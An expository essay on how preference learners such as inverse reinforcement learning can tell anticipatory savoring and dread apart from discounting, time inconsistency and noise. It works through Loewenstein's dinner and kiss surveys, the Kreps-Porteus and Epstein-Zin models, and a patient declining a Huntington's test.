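# Telling anticipatory utility apart from impatience, time inconsistency and noise in preference learning

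## What a preference learner sees and what anticipation adds

Anticipatory utility is well-being that a person feels now because of what they believe about the future. It includes savoring, as when people enjoy a holiday for weeks before it starts, and dread, as when they suffer for days before an operation. *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (Loewenstein, 1987) builds both feelings into a model of choice over time and uses it to explain why someone who is generally impatient might still put off a pleasure or hurry to get a pain over with.

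A preference learner is any method that infers what someone wants from their choices. Economists use such methods to predict how people will respond to a new tax, and engineers use them in recommendation systems and AI assistants. Because these methods use data on choices but not feelings, they can easily misclassify savoring or dread as impatience, a plan the person won't follow, or a mistake.

### Two cases

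A woman can have a free dinner at a fine French restaurant this weekend or next, and will eat at home on the other. She picks next weekend. *Negative Time Preference* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1991) reports that 84% of 37 Yale undergraduates made the same choice.

Perhaps she enjoys having a week to look forward to it. An assistant that manages her calendar should then leave the date alone and pass on good news early. Perhaps she gives later pleasures more weight than earlier ones, in which case the assistant should postpone all her treats, including surprises. Perhaps she is putting off the bother of dressing up and crossing town, and will put it off again next Saturday. A booking she cannot cancel would then help her. Or perhaps she did not care which weekend it was and clicked at random, and the assistant should learn nothing from her choice.

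The other person is a man whose mother had Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable disorder that affects movement, thought and mood. He has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. The clinic offers a free blood test that would tell him whether he does, but he declines it. If he declines because he could not bear waiting for symptoms after a bad result, the clinic should leave him alone. If he discounts the future steeply, the benefits of planning ahead look small to him beside several tedious consultations, and a shorter procedure might change his mind. If he has meant to go every spring for ten years but keeps putting it off, he needs a fixed appointment. And if he thinks his risk is 5%, someone should tell him it is 50%.

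Neither case isolates the effect of anticipation. Loewenstein and Prelec call the taste for saving the best until last "overdetermined" because savoring contributes to it, but people also get used to what they have and feel any decline as a loss. People can feel that kind of loss only over a sequence of events, but they can savor a single event. Loewenstein and Prelec therefore asked Harvard undergraduates who preferred French food whether they would rather have a single French dinner in one month or in two. Only 20% chose two months. When a Greek dinner was added in the other month, 57% of the same students wanted the French dinner last. So savoring probably accounts for only part of the 84%, and all of these results come from questionnaires about hypothetical choices.

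People give different reasons for avoiding the test. According to the 2024 clinical primer *Huntington's disease*, fewer than 20% of at-risk people without symptoms ask for it, mainly because no treatment alters the course of the disease. British insurers may also ask for the result when a customer wants more than £500,000 of cover, which is an ordinary reason to avoid the test. In *1993–2014*, a study of two decades of testing at the University of Genoa, 120 applicants filled in a questionnaire, and their main reason against testing was that a positive result would be hard to accept. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists fear of the result, worry about the effect on children and simply deciding not to know.

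### Utility, time and noise

Choice data consist of the options a person had, what they knew at the time, and what they chose, though information about what they knew is often missing. Utility is a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory uses expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

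A discount function D(T) is the weight a person gives to an outcome T periods away, relative to the same outcome now. Exponential discounting sets D(T) = γ^T, with γ usually a little below 1, so each further period of waiting reduces the weight by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting sets D(T) = 1/(1 + kT), with k above 0, so each further period reduces the weight by a smaller proportion than the one before.

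The difference matters because it determines whether people follow through on their plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying the membership has a utility of −1, exercising one period later has a utility of −16, and the benefit one period after that has a utility of 30. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy the membership. When it is time to exercise, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. This is time inconsistency, which means preferring one plan in advance and another when the time comes, without learning anything new or changing tastes. Among discount functions that depend only on the length of the delay, only exponential ones never produce it.

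If the dinner is a pure pleasure, neither formula fits the woman's choice. Under both, D falls with delay, so anyone who follows them takes the better meal first. A learner restricted to these formulas and to error-free choice must therefore infer that she likes eating at home more than she likes French food. By the same logic, it must infer that someone who asks for the dentist's first free appointment likes going to the dentist. To infer instead that the woman prefers the French dinner, the analyst has to let D rise above 1, which economists call negative time preference, or allow for noise.

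Preference learners usually allow for error with softmax noise, a choice model in which people choose better options more often but not always, and equal options equally often. The probability of choosing an option with utility U is proportional to exp(αU). At α = 0 choice is random, and as α grows people choose the best option almost every time. Suppose the dinner is worth 10 and a meal at home 0, a week's delay takes off 1%, and α = 1. The early dinner is then worth 10 and the late one 9.9. On these assumptions the probability of choosing the late dinner is 47.5%, so a learner can infer almost nothing from a single postponement.

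"Noise" need not mean error. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula for people who make no mistakes but whose tastes shift from one occasion to the next for reasons that only they, not the analyst, can see.

### News

A person's prior is what they believe before a message arrives, and their posterior is what they believe afterward. An information structure, or signal, specifies how likely each message is in each state of the world. The blood test is a simple signal in which carriers always receive "positive" and everyone else always receives "negative".

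Suppose the signal is less precise, such as a slight tremor that a doctor finds in 60% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the message in that state, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. If the man starts with a 50% probability of being a carrier, a tremor raises it to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 75%, and no tremor lowers it to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.40) = 33%. Weighted by how often each message comes, the two posteriors average 50%, the same as the prior. This holds for every signal, so nobody who follows Bayes' rule can expect news to raise or lower their belief on average.

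Information is instrumental if it could change a later action or outcome, and non-instrumental if it cannot. Suppose the man must decide whether to keep working or retire early. If he is healthy, working gives him 10 and retiring gives 6; if he carries the gene, they give 2 and 5. Without the test he keeps working, for an expected utility of 6. With the test he can decide after learning the result, which raises his expected utility to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the test is worth 1.5 to him. In the standard theory, the value of information can be zero but never negative, because a person can always ignore the message.

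Explaining why someone refuses a free test therefore requires a hidden drawback, a failure of planning or belief, or a change to the theory. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, review the case for changing the theory so that information can enter the utility function directly. People would then have a reason to avoid information even when it is free and useful and no one else could exploit their knowing it.

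The Huntington's test does look useful. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) found that untested people make decisions such as when to retire as if they did not have the disease, while people with a confirmed diagnosis behave differently. The test may soon become more useful, because the American drug regulator aims to decide by 1 May 2027 on what could be the first approved treatment to slow the disease (HDBuzz, *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, November 2026). If many more people got tested after an approval, that would not show why they had stayed away before, since a treatable diagnosis is both more useful to know and less dreadful to hear.

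Lotteries give purer cases of non-instrumental information. The date of the prize stays fixed, and the person chooses whether to learn the result sooner (early resolution) or later (late resolution). If they can't use the result in between, only a feeling or a mistake about it can make them strictly prefer one or the other.

### Running a model of choice backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed sequential behavior, given a model of how the person chooses. A reward function is utility entered moment by moment. In outline the method goes like this:

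1. List the states the world can be in, the actions open to the person, and the probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.
2. Propose a reward r(s, a) for each action in each state.
3. Work out the long-run value of each action, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′), where V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′.
4. Turn these values into predicted choice probabilities, normally with softmax.
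5. Compare the predictions with what the person did, and revise the reward until they fit. A Bayesian version starts from a prior over reward functions and ends with a posterior.

Steps 3 and 4 make up the model of how people choose, and the answer depends heavily on them. IRL methods assume that behavior is optimal apart from decision noise, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) puts it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, object that people are often still finding out what they like, which is a problem for a personal assistant that has to learn from them in the meantime. Another weakness is the discount rate, which the analyst must either assume or fit, as *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes. The paper adds that an artificial adviser might help people by correcting their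 inconsistencies, though that depends on whether they really are inconsistencies.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show how much an inferred preference depends on the learner's model of the agent. Their simulated walker eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner that assumes consistent plans infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café and twice gave in to temptation on the way.

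Revealed-preference analysis, the older economic approach, assumes less. It tests whether any utility function of a given kind could account for the choices by checking whether a set of inequalities has a solution. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the approach to people who gather information before they act, without requiring the analyst to know what signals they saw. The analysis typically yields a set of utility functions because many fit the same choices, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains.

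In the dinner example, the French meal has utility F and a meal at home has utility H. If the woman chooses the French meal whenever both are available on the same night, then F > H. Her decision to wait implies D(0)H + D(1)F ≥ D(0)F + D(1)H, which rearranges to (D(0) − D(1))(H − F) ≥ 0. With D(1) below D(0), no values of F and H satisfy both conditions, so the analyst learns that the model is wrong. IRL with softmax noise would not reveal this, because it gives every choice some probability. It would return a reward function and a larger estimate of noise.

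Letting D(1) exceed 1 removes the contradiction but creates a problem of identification, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation. Suppose the woman discounts in the ordinary way, with γ = 0.9 a week, and also gets savoring worth a fifth of a treat's utility from a week of looking forward to it. A treat worth 10 tonight is then worth 2 + 9 = 11 if it comes next week. If she instead feels no savoring and has D(1) = 1.1, the treat next week is also worth 11. The two explanations are observationally equivalent for sure treats at these two dates, meaning that they predict the same choices in every such situation, so more choices of this kind would not separate them.

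A choice about when to hear news might tell savoring apart from D(1) = 1.1 with no savoring. Suppose a coin flip decides whether she gets the dinner next week, and she can hear the result either tonight or at the restaurant door. With D(1) = 1.1 and no savoring, she does not care when she hears, since the prospect is worth 5.5 either way. With savoring, her choice depends on how the pleasure varies with the odds. If a half chance gives only a quarter of the pleasure of a certainty, a week of not knowing brings 0.5 in savoring, while hearing tonight brings 2 half of the time, or 1 on average, so she will want to hear tonight. But if a half chance gives exactly half the pleasure, savoring comes to 1 in both cases, and she is again indifferent, so her choice cannot distinguish the two explanations.

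Standard IRL can represent at most that last case. It assigns reward to states of the world and actions. When the person is unsure of the state, the model tracks their belief b, a probability for each state, but the reward of holding a belief is only the average Σ b(s) r(s, a) (Wei, 2024, *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*). A fifty-fifty belief is therefore worth exactly the midpoint between the two certainties, and not knowing adds no distress or comfort of its own in this model. Evans and colleagues model ignorance and false belief, but in their model too, beliefs only guide action. Their model could explain the man's refusal of his test as the result of a false belief, an inconsistent plan or noise, but not of dread.

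To represent anticipatory utility, the modeler has to include the belief itself in the state that earns reward. Robotics already has a framework for this. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) uses a framework in which part of the reward depends directly on the belief, for instance on how uncertain it is, so a robot can earn reward just by learning where it is. With the sign reversed, the same term describes someone who would rather not find out. Economists have built models of human utility from beliefs on the same principle.

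## The view that people have preferences over their own beliefs

A man who may carry the gene for Huntington's disease may live for years before any symptoms start. His beliefs during those years make them better or worse, whatever happens afterward. If he gives something up to protect those years, he may still understand the odds and have no trouble sticking to a plan. He cares how he feels in the meantime, as he might care about sleeping well. People who treat anticipation as a real preference see nothing irrational in this.

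Epstein (2008), in *Living with Risk*, argues that the time a person has to live with a risk is as much a part of the risk as its average payoff or its variance. He gives the analogy of a woman who prefers coffee to orange juice when there is sugar, and orange juice when there isn't. Her choices are consistent because sweetened and unsweetened coffee are different goods. Similarly, a lottery ticket she can dream about for two months is a different good from one with its draw tomorrow.

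Many theorists resisted the idea that people have preferences over their own beliefs. Andrew Caplin, an economist who helped build the main model of anticipatory feelings, recalls on the web page *Anticipatory Utility* that they considered it against the rules to model forces such as fear, which affect ordinary choices only indirectly. He answers that the same rule would exclude models of utility and beliefs. The page also describes an AIDS policy design meant to encourage testing while taking people's fear of it as given.

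### Feelings as a function of belief

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, divide a person's life into two periods. In the first, the person has feelings about the second that depend on what they believe will happen. In the second, the uncertainty ends and the outcome arrives. The person maximizes expected utility as usual, but the outcomes include their own states of mind. This model extends the idea in Loewenstein's 1987 model from pleasures and pains that people know are coming to ones that may never come.

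The general model lets feelings depend on any feature of a belief. In a simpler version, they depend only on m, the expected utility of the second period. The person's total value is then

A(m) + γm,

where A(m) is savoring if positive and dread if negative, and γ discounts the second period.

In the earlier coin flip for the French dinner, which is worth 10, savoring was 2 when the dinner was certain and 0.5 when the chance was one half, which fits A(m) = m²/50. With γ at 0.9, hearing the result tonight is worth 0.5 × (2 + 9) = 5.5 to the woman, and hearing it at the restaurant door is worth 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, so she wants to hear tonight.

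Now suppose A(m) = 0.632√m. A dinner she is sure of still gives savoring of 2, but a half chance of one gives 1.4. Hearing tonight is still worth 5.5, while waiting is worth 1.4 + 4.5 = 5.9, so she would rather not find out tonight.

Only the curvature of A differs between the two cases. Posteriors average out to the prior, so news does not change the average of m, and the γm term drops out of the comparison. If A is convex (steeper as m rises), news raises the average feeling, as it would for someone whose doubt spoils their pleasure. If A is concave (flatter as m rises), news lowers it, as it would for someone who is happy with a little hope. If A is a straight line, the person does not care when they hear the news, however strong their feelings are.

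Dread of a bad result can outweigh a test's practical benefit. In the earlier example, the man's expected future utility was 6 without the test, 10 after a good result and 5 after a bad one, so the test was worth 1.5. If we ignore discounting and assume that A(10) = 0, A(6) = −1 and A(5) = −6, he gets 6 − 1 = 5 without the test. With it, he gets 10 half of the time and 5 − 6 = −1 the other half, for an average of 4.5. He therefore turns down a free and useful test, even though his beliefs are correct and his plans don't change. If A(5) were −4 instead of −6, his average with the test would be 5.5 and he would take it.

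The drawback of this model is that it includes states of mind, which choices do not show directly. Epstein notes that Caplin and Leahy later acknowledged this problem and suggested surveys, physiological measures and brain scans as sources of evidence.

### When a lottery resolves

Economists had a theory of timing preferences more than twenty years earlier, and it did not rely on psychology. In *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, Kreps and Porteus (1978) set out axioms for a person who distinguishes between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. They showed that no single utility function on payoffs can represent such a person's choices.

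In the two-period case, the person calculates the expected utility m that would follow each possible message, applies an increasing function φ to it, and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its message. The function φ is an aggregator because it combines what the person learns early with what is left to resolve later. The person prefers early resolution if φ is convex and late resolution if it is concave. If φ is linear, the model reduces to standard expected utility.

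Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, give the example of a doctoral student who is about to spend a month in France, already paid for. The examiners have graded his papers, and he can learn the result before he leaves or when he gets back. Chew and Epstein think some students would want to know before leaving, some would rather wait, and some would not mind. They regard all three attitudes as rational.

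The woman's choices fit this model exactly. Let φ(m) = 0.9m + m²/50. Then φ(10) = 11, φ(5) = 5 and φ(0) = 0, so early resolution is worth 5.5 and late resolution 5, as before. Replacing m²/50 with 0.632√m makes φ concave, and early resolution is then worth 5.5 and late resolution 5.9. The analyst can convert any A this way by setting φ(m) = γm + A(m), as long as φ is increasing. The analyst can also start with any φ, subtract γm and call the remainder anticipation. The two models are therefore observationally equivalent for choices about when to hear the result of a lottery.

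### Turning down a free option

Epstein looks for the difference in another kind of choice, between menus of options for later. For example, a woman has a lotto ticket with its draw in two months. The chance of winning is worth 4 to her, and each month of dreaming about it adds 2. She could instead have a sure prize worth 7, paid on the day of the draw. Today the ticket is worth 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so she prefers it. If the draw were a month away, the ticket would be worth 6 and she would prefer the prize.

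Suppose someone now offers to let her keep the ticket for a month and then swap it for the prize if she likes. After a month, only one month of dreaming will remain, so the ticket will be worth 6 and she will swap. She can't enjoy dreaming about a ticket she knows she will give up, so the flexible offer is worth only 7 to her. She does better to turn down the free option and commit to the ticket now.

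In Kreps and Porteus's model, a menu is always as good as the best option on it, because people expect to rank the options next month as they rank them today. Epstein replaces that assumption with Expected Stationarity, under which people expect to judge a risk that ends one period later in the same way whatever the date. Anyone who satisfies Epstein's axioms and cares when risks resolve will sometimes prefer to limit their own choices. The result is a kind of inconsistency between plans and later choices that the person foresees and manages.

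Anxiety works in a similar way. A homeowner worried about fire may buy insurance today for peace of mind. If she expects that she wouldn't bother to buy it once most of the worrying was behind her, she would rather lock it in now than keep her options open. Epstein proves that an anxious person, as he defines one, never strictly prefers to commit to going uninsured. If two anxious people rank sure outcomes alike, he counts the second as more anxious than the first if she wants to lock in insurance at every price at which the first does.

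Epstein concludes from this that an analyst cannot infer anticipatory feelings only from how a person ranks lotteries by when they resolve, and must also see how the person chooses between menus. A wish to commit is not enough either, because someone who expects to become more reckless may want to restrict their later choices without caring when lotteries resolve.

The theory covers only risky prospects, so it does not apply to a dinner that is certain to take place. It also assumes that people foresee how their feelings will change, an assumption that Epstein admits may fail when anxiety is intense, as it can be around a medical diagnosis.

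His labels can also be misleading. He calls people anxious if they want news early and savoring if they want it late. By that definition, the man who refuses his blood test is savoring, even if he refuses it because he dreads a bad result.

### Timing preferences without feelings

The main difficulty for the emotional reading is that theories with no feelings in them predict the same timing choices. The best known comes from Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*. They wanted to separate how much people dislike risk from how willing they are to move consumption from one date to another, because the standard model ties the two together. In their formula, the utility U of a consumption stream satisfies

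U_t^ρ = (1 − β)c_t^ρ + β[E(U_{t+1}^η)]^(ρ/η),

where c is consumption and β is the weight on the future. Risk aversion is 1 − η, and the dislike of uneven consumption over time is 1 − ρ. People with these preferences want early resolution whenever the first is larger than the second.

Suppose a person will consume 1 unit next year and either 16 or 0 the year after, depending on a coin toss. Let β = ρ = ½, and let last-year utility equal consumption. If η is also ½, the prospect is worth 2.25 whether someone tosses the coin next year or the year after. If η is instead ¼, which makes the person a little more averse to risk, the prospect is worth 1.71 with the early toss and 1 with the late one. The person now strongly prefers early news, although the change in η had nothing to do with worry.

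*How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) shows how large this side effect can be. With some values of η and ρ that finance researchers often use to help explain stock and bond prices, a person would give up 25% to 30% of lifetime consumption to have all its risk resolved next month, even though they could not act on the news. Epstein and his coauthors find this implausible. They add that anxiety cannot justify the figure within the model, because anxious people become more willing to bear a risk as its date approaches and the formula does not allow that.

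Ordinary financial data would not reveal the preference either. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) studies an alternative model in which people do not care when risk resolves. Under certain conditions on asset returns, they save and invest exactly as people with Epstein-Zin preferences do. Choices between consumption streams can be misleading too. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) compares one coin flip that settles all future consumption with a separate flip each period. The single flip brings the news sooner, but separate flips spread the risk, so even a person who likes early news may choose them.

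The Epstein-Zin explanation is testable because, once the analyst has measured a person's attitudes to risk and to uneven consumption, the formula fixes how much that person should pay for early resolution. Kubler and his coauthors describe a 2022 experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer that tested this prediction. About 40% of the subjects did not care about timing, and the amounts people would pay were negatively correlated with the amounts the formula predicted. This is evidence against Epstein-Zin preferences as the source of timing choices, but it does not rule out the more general Kreps-Porteus model, since φ can take whatever shape the choices require.

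Another rival explanation is that people prefer early resolution because of plans the analyst can't see, rather than because of feelings. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, prove that any preference for early resolution that meets their axioms can be modeled as if the person takes some unobserved action between the news and the outcome. They credit Kreps and Porteus with an early version of the idea.

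Perhaps the woman wants to hear tonight whether she has won the dinner so that she can book a babysitter. Suppose a sitter adds 2 to the value of the evening if the dinner takes place and subtracts 1 if it does not. If she hears tonight, she books only when she has won, and her average is 0.5 × (9 + 2) = 5.5. If she has to wait, she books anyway, and her average is 4.5 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 5. Savoring produced the same numbers. With enough possible preparations that subtract different amounts if the dinner does not take place, hidden planning can approximate any convex A as closely as the analyst likes.

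Private plans can't imitate a concave φ. They never give a person a reason to refuse news, because the person can always ignore it and do what they would have done without it. Something else must explain the man who declines a free test, though the explanation still need not be emotional. A concave φ could explain his choice, and so could the mechanism in *Subjective functions* (2025), which models an agent drawn to situations where it expects things to turn out better than it had estimated. If the agent's estimates are too optimistic, news will tend to disappoint it, and it will avoid finding out.

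A strict preference about timing therefore rejects the standard model, but by itself it does not show that the person feels anything.

### Which outcomes and which delays matter

Defenders of anticipation can reply that a theory based on feelings yields its own predictions about which outcomes and delays will matter. In the Kreps-Porteus model, only expected utility enters φ, so a person who wants early news about one gamble must also want it about any other with the same odds and utilities. But someone's feelings might lead them to ask at once whether they got a bonus and put off learning whether they carry a gene, even if the two gambles match in odds and utilities. No single φ can produce that pattern, and neither can the simple function A(m). Caplin and Leahy's general model can, because it lets feelings depend on what the outcome is as well as on how good it is.

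Anticipation also differs from curiosity. Chew and Epstein change their example so that the student has a job offer from one of two schools he likes equally, but does not yet know which. They think it plausible that more people would not care when they found out here than with the exam result. A curious student would still want to know, but one who looks forward only to having a good job would be no happier for knowing which school it was.

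Delay gives another way to tell the explanations apart. *Why wait?* (2026) models dread as a disutility that builds up while a person waits, in proportion to the size of the loss. If putting off a loss of 100 by a week reduces its weight by 1 through discounting but adds 3 in dread, the person will want to get it over with. If savoring from an uncertain prospect builds up in the same way and A is convex, early news becomes more valuable with every extra week between the news and the outcome. By contrast, a woman who only needs to book a sitter gains nothing from extra notice once she has enough time to do it.

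These predictions test the emotional model only if the analyst commits to them before looking at the choices, because a model with a separate A for every outcome and delay could fit almost anything. The stakes must also be large enough, and the delays long enough, for people to feel something. Epstein thought that the relevant periods were days or weeks, not minutes, and that the experiments he knew of on delayed risks used stakes too small to cause anxiety or savoring.

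An assistant could test the babysitter explanation by offering the woman a sitter she can cancel for free at the restaurant door. She would then book one in any case, and hearing tonight and hearing at the door would both be worth 5.5. If she still wants to hear tonight, the sitter was not the reason. The same test would not work for mental preparation, which Ergin and Sarver also count as a hidden action, because the assistant cannot make that preparation free to cancel.

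## The view that savoring and dread are a form of time discounting

A skeptic might agree that the woman looks forward to her French dinner but see no need for a theory of anticipation. Looking forward to the dinner makes its value to her depend on when it happens, and a discount function can represent that dependence. If some discount function D(T) predicts all her choices about when things happen, a preference learner can fit D(T) without modeling her feelings.

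### The postponed kiss

Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates to name the most they would pay now for a kiss from the movie star of their choice, either immediately or after a delay of three hours to ten years. He also asked what they would pay to gain $4, to avoid losing $4 or $1,000, and to avoid a non-lethal electric shock. The table gives the average payment for getting the kiss and for avoiding the shock, as a multiple of what the same person would pay with no delay.

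| Delay | Kiss | Avoiding the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

The sums of money lost value with delay, as standard theory predicts. With a ten-year delay, they were worth between 21% and 68% of their immediate value.

The samples were small, the questions were hypothetical, and the peak for the kiss has a standard error of 0.49. But Loewenstein chose the kiss to exclude two ordinary reasons for waiting. Three days give someone hardly more time to prepare than one day, and a movie star's kiss will be as scarce in three days as it is now. He found a similar pattern with a more mundane task. Another group of 37 people wanted $30 on average to clean 100 hamster cages in the coming week and $37 to do it in a year, paid immediately in both cases. Only two asked for less to do it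 later.

In Loewenstein's model, a pleasure lasts for a time L, and at every moment before it starts the person has a feeling in proportion to it. The strength of the feeling, α, depends on how vividly they can imagine the pleasure, and the feeling fades with distance at a rate f. The person discounts everything, feelings included, at an ordinary rate r. They will put the pleasure off if

(α/f)(1 − e^(−fL)) > 1 − e^(−rL).

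The left side is the savoring they gain from a moment's delay, and the right side is what they lose because the pleasure comes later. For a very brief pleasure the condition reduces to α > r, and for a permanent one to α > f. Loewenstein assumes that f is larger than r, so people should postpone a kiss more readily than a new house. By the same logic, they should want to get a shock over with but put off losing a leg.

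### Turning anticipation into a discount function

The skeptic can accept this model and show that it is equivalent to a discount function. Suppose an outcome with utility u will happen in T weeks, and ignore how long it lasts.

1. After t weeks the outcome is T − t weeks away, and the person feels αδ^(T−t)u. Here δ is the share of the feeling that survives each extra week of distance.
2. Today they give that feeling a weight of γ^t, where γ is their ordinary discount factor, so it contributes αγ^tδ^(T−t)u.
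3. They add up these contributions from t = 0 to t = T − 1, and then add the outcome itself, which is worth γ^T u.

The total is u × D(T), where

D(T) = γ^T + α Σ γ^t δ^(T−t).

If δ equals γ, each of the T terms in the sum is γ^T, and the formula becomes D(T) = γ^T(1 + αT). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.3, D rises from 1 with no delay to 1.17 at a delay of one week and about 1.49 at six weeks, then falls. The answers about the kiss have roughly this shape.

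Suppose the woman can have a treat worth 10 in three weeks. Valued today, each week of savoring is worth 2.19 and the treat itself is worth 7.29, for a total of 13.85. Someone who feels nothing in advance, but gives any outcome three weeks away a weight of 1.385, also values the treat at 13.85. The two people also agree about every other date. Since both add up the values of separate outcomes, they agree about every schedule of treats and chores too.

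The same function applies to dread. With these numbers, a dental visit worth −10 today is worth less than −10 if it is scheduled for any date in the next 17 weeks, and more than −10 from week 18 on. Someone who must go within four months will therefore take the first appointment, while someone with no deadline will put it off. Loewenstein describes this behavior in people who avoid the dentist until a reminder card arrives and then ask to come in at once. The function also implies time inconsistency because it is not exponential.

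Loewenstein knew that an observer could make this translation. He reserves "discounting" for the rate r and uses "devaluing" for the rate that an observer would estimate by ignoring anticipation. In the example, the woman's true discount rate is 10% a week. A learner that watches her choose between a treat today and one next week will find that she values the later treat 17% more, but if she is choosing between weeks 30 and 31, it will find that she values the later treat 7% less. Loewenstein concludes that estimates from short delays are the most misleading.

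Even a learner with the right formula may not recover a person's discount rate. When γ and δ differ, D(T) is a weighted sum of γ^T and δ^T, so the learner can swap γ and δ and adjust α without changing any prediction. A person with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.8 and α = 0.3 makes the same choices as one with γ = 0.8, δ = 0.95 and α = 0.41, but the first discounts by 5% a week and the second by 20%. A learner that adopted Loewenstein's assumption that feelings fade faster than the discount factor falls would choose the first. He assumes this because most people save for retirement long before they start to savor it.

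### When the outcome is uncertain

The translation also works for lotteries. Let m_t be the expected utility of the outcome given what the woman knows at date t, and suppose her feeling is proportional to m_t and equals αδ^(T−t)m_t. If she follows Bayes' rule, m_t equals m_0 on average, by the law of iterated expectations. Her feeling at date t is therefore αδ^(T−t)m_0 on average, whatever news she gets, and the prospect is worth m_0 × D(T).

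For example, suppose a coin flip decides whether she gets the treat in three weeks. If she hears the result tonight, she has a half chance of a prospect worth 13.85, which is worth 6.93. If she hears it only on the night of the treat, she gets half the savoring in each of the three weeks, worth 3.28 in total, and a half chance of the treat, worth 3.65, which also add up to 6.93.

So no choice among dated lotteries can distinguish linear savoring from a discount function, no matter when the lotteries resolve. This is the best argument for the discounting view. It also means neither theory gives the man at risk of Huntington's disease a reason to turn down a free and useful test.

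The equivalence holds under three conditions. One is that people follow Bayes' rule, which fails when an event is a complete surprise. Suppose an assistant plans a dinner for the woman without her knowing. If she normally savors dinners in advance, she can't savor this one, so it would be worth 7.29 to her in three weeks and 10 tonight, and the assistant should serve it tonight. If she has no feelings about the future and D(3) is 1.385, the dinner in three weeks is worth 13.85 and the assistant should wait. The assistant can't work out which to do from her past choices, because she knew about every dinner she chose.

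Feelings must also be linear in expected utility, because the timing of news matters if A is curved. And when people choose again later, they must ignore the feelings they have already had. Suppose the woman has looked forward to a dinner for three weeks when a friend asks to move it. If she refuses because moving it would spoil those weeks of happy expectation, her choice depends on how long she has already waited, which D(T) leaves out because it depends only on the time left to wait.

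### Different goods

A discount function describes someone's attitude to time, so it should apply to everything they want, whereas savoring should depend on what they are waiting for. Loewenstein's survey appears to favor savoring, since the same students valued a kiss more when it was delayed but valued money less.

But money is a poor comparison. Anyone who can save and borrow should take whichever payment is worth more at the market rate of interest, however patient they are, and then spend the money when they like. Loewenstein himself makes this point against a study that inferred people's discount rates from whether they bought cheap air conditioners or efficient ones. People can't save or borrow a kiss, and this may explain the difference between the kiss and the money more than savoring does.

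The skeptic can also allow a separate discount function for each good. Cosaert and Potoms (2023), in *Intertemporal consumption with anticipating, remembering, and experiencing selves*, object that the number of parameters then grows with the number of goods multiplied by the number of dates. A savoring model needs fewer parameters. If all goods share γ and δ and differ only in vividness, then the extra weight D(T) − γ^T is proportional to α at every delay. A kiss with α = 0.3 should get three times as much extra weight as a movie ticket with α = 0.1, whether the delay is a day or a month. Separate discount functions could also follow this pattern, but the discounting view gives no reason to expect it. An analyst could test for it by asking about several goods at several delays.

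Another of Loewenstein's results counts against discount functions of any shape. When students expected to eat at home on the third weekend, 84% put off their French dinner by a week. But 57% of the same students wanted the French dinner on the first weekend when they would have a lobster dinner on the third weekend either way. Under any D(T), the lobster adds the same amount to both options, so it cannot change the choice.

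The lobster dinner cannot change the choice under linear savoring either. To explain the switch, Loewenstein has to assume that each additional pleasure felt at the same time adds less to well-being, so that someone already looking forward to lobster gains little from also anticipating French food. The students may instead have wanted to space out two rich meals. Either way, the result rules out the simple version of both theories.

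### Household spending

Cosaert and Potoms looked for savoring in the purchases of 2,052 Spanish households, each of which reported its spending on eight kinds of nondurable goods in four consecutive quarters between 1985 and 1996. In their model, a household gets utility from goods when it consumes them, and also anticipatory utility that counts for more the later the consumption comes, by up to 20% a quarter. They did not assume a formula for either kind of utility. For each household, they checked whether any pair of utility functions could account for its purchases at the prices it faced.

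They run the same check on three other models. The first has neither anticipation nor time discounting. The second replaces anticipation with happy memories, which give more weight to early consumption. The third includes both anticipation and memories. Every household would pass the check for a model that can explain any purchases, so they also generate random purchases and count how many pass.

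| Model | Singles who pass | Couples who pass | Random purchases that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| Anticipation | 49% | 46% | 23% |
| Memories | 82% | 80% | 70% |
| Both | 95% | 96% | 88% |

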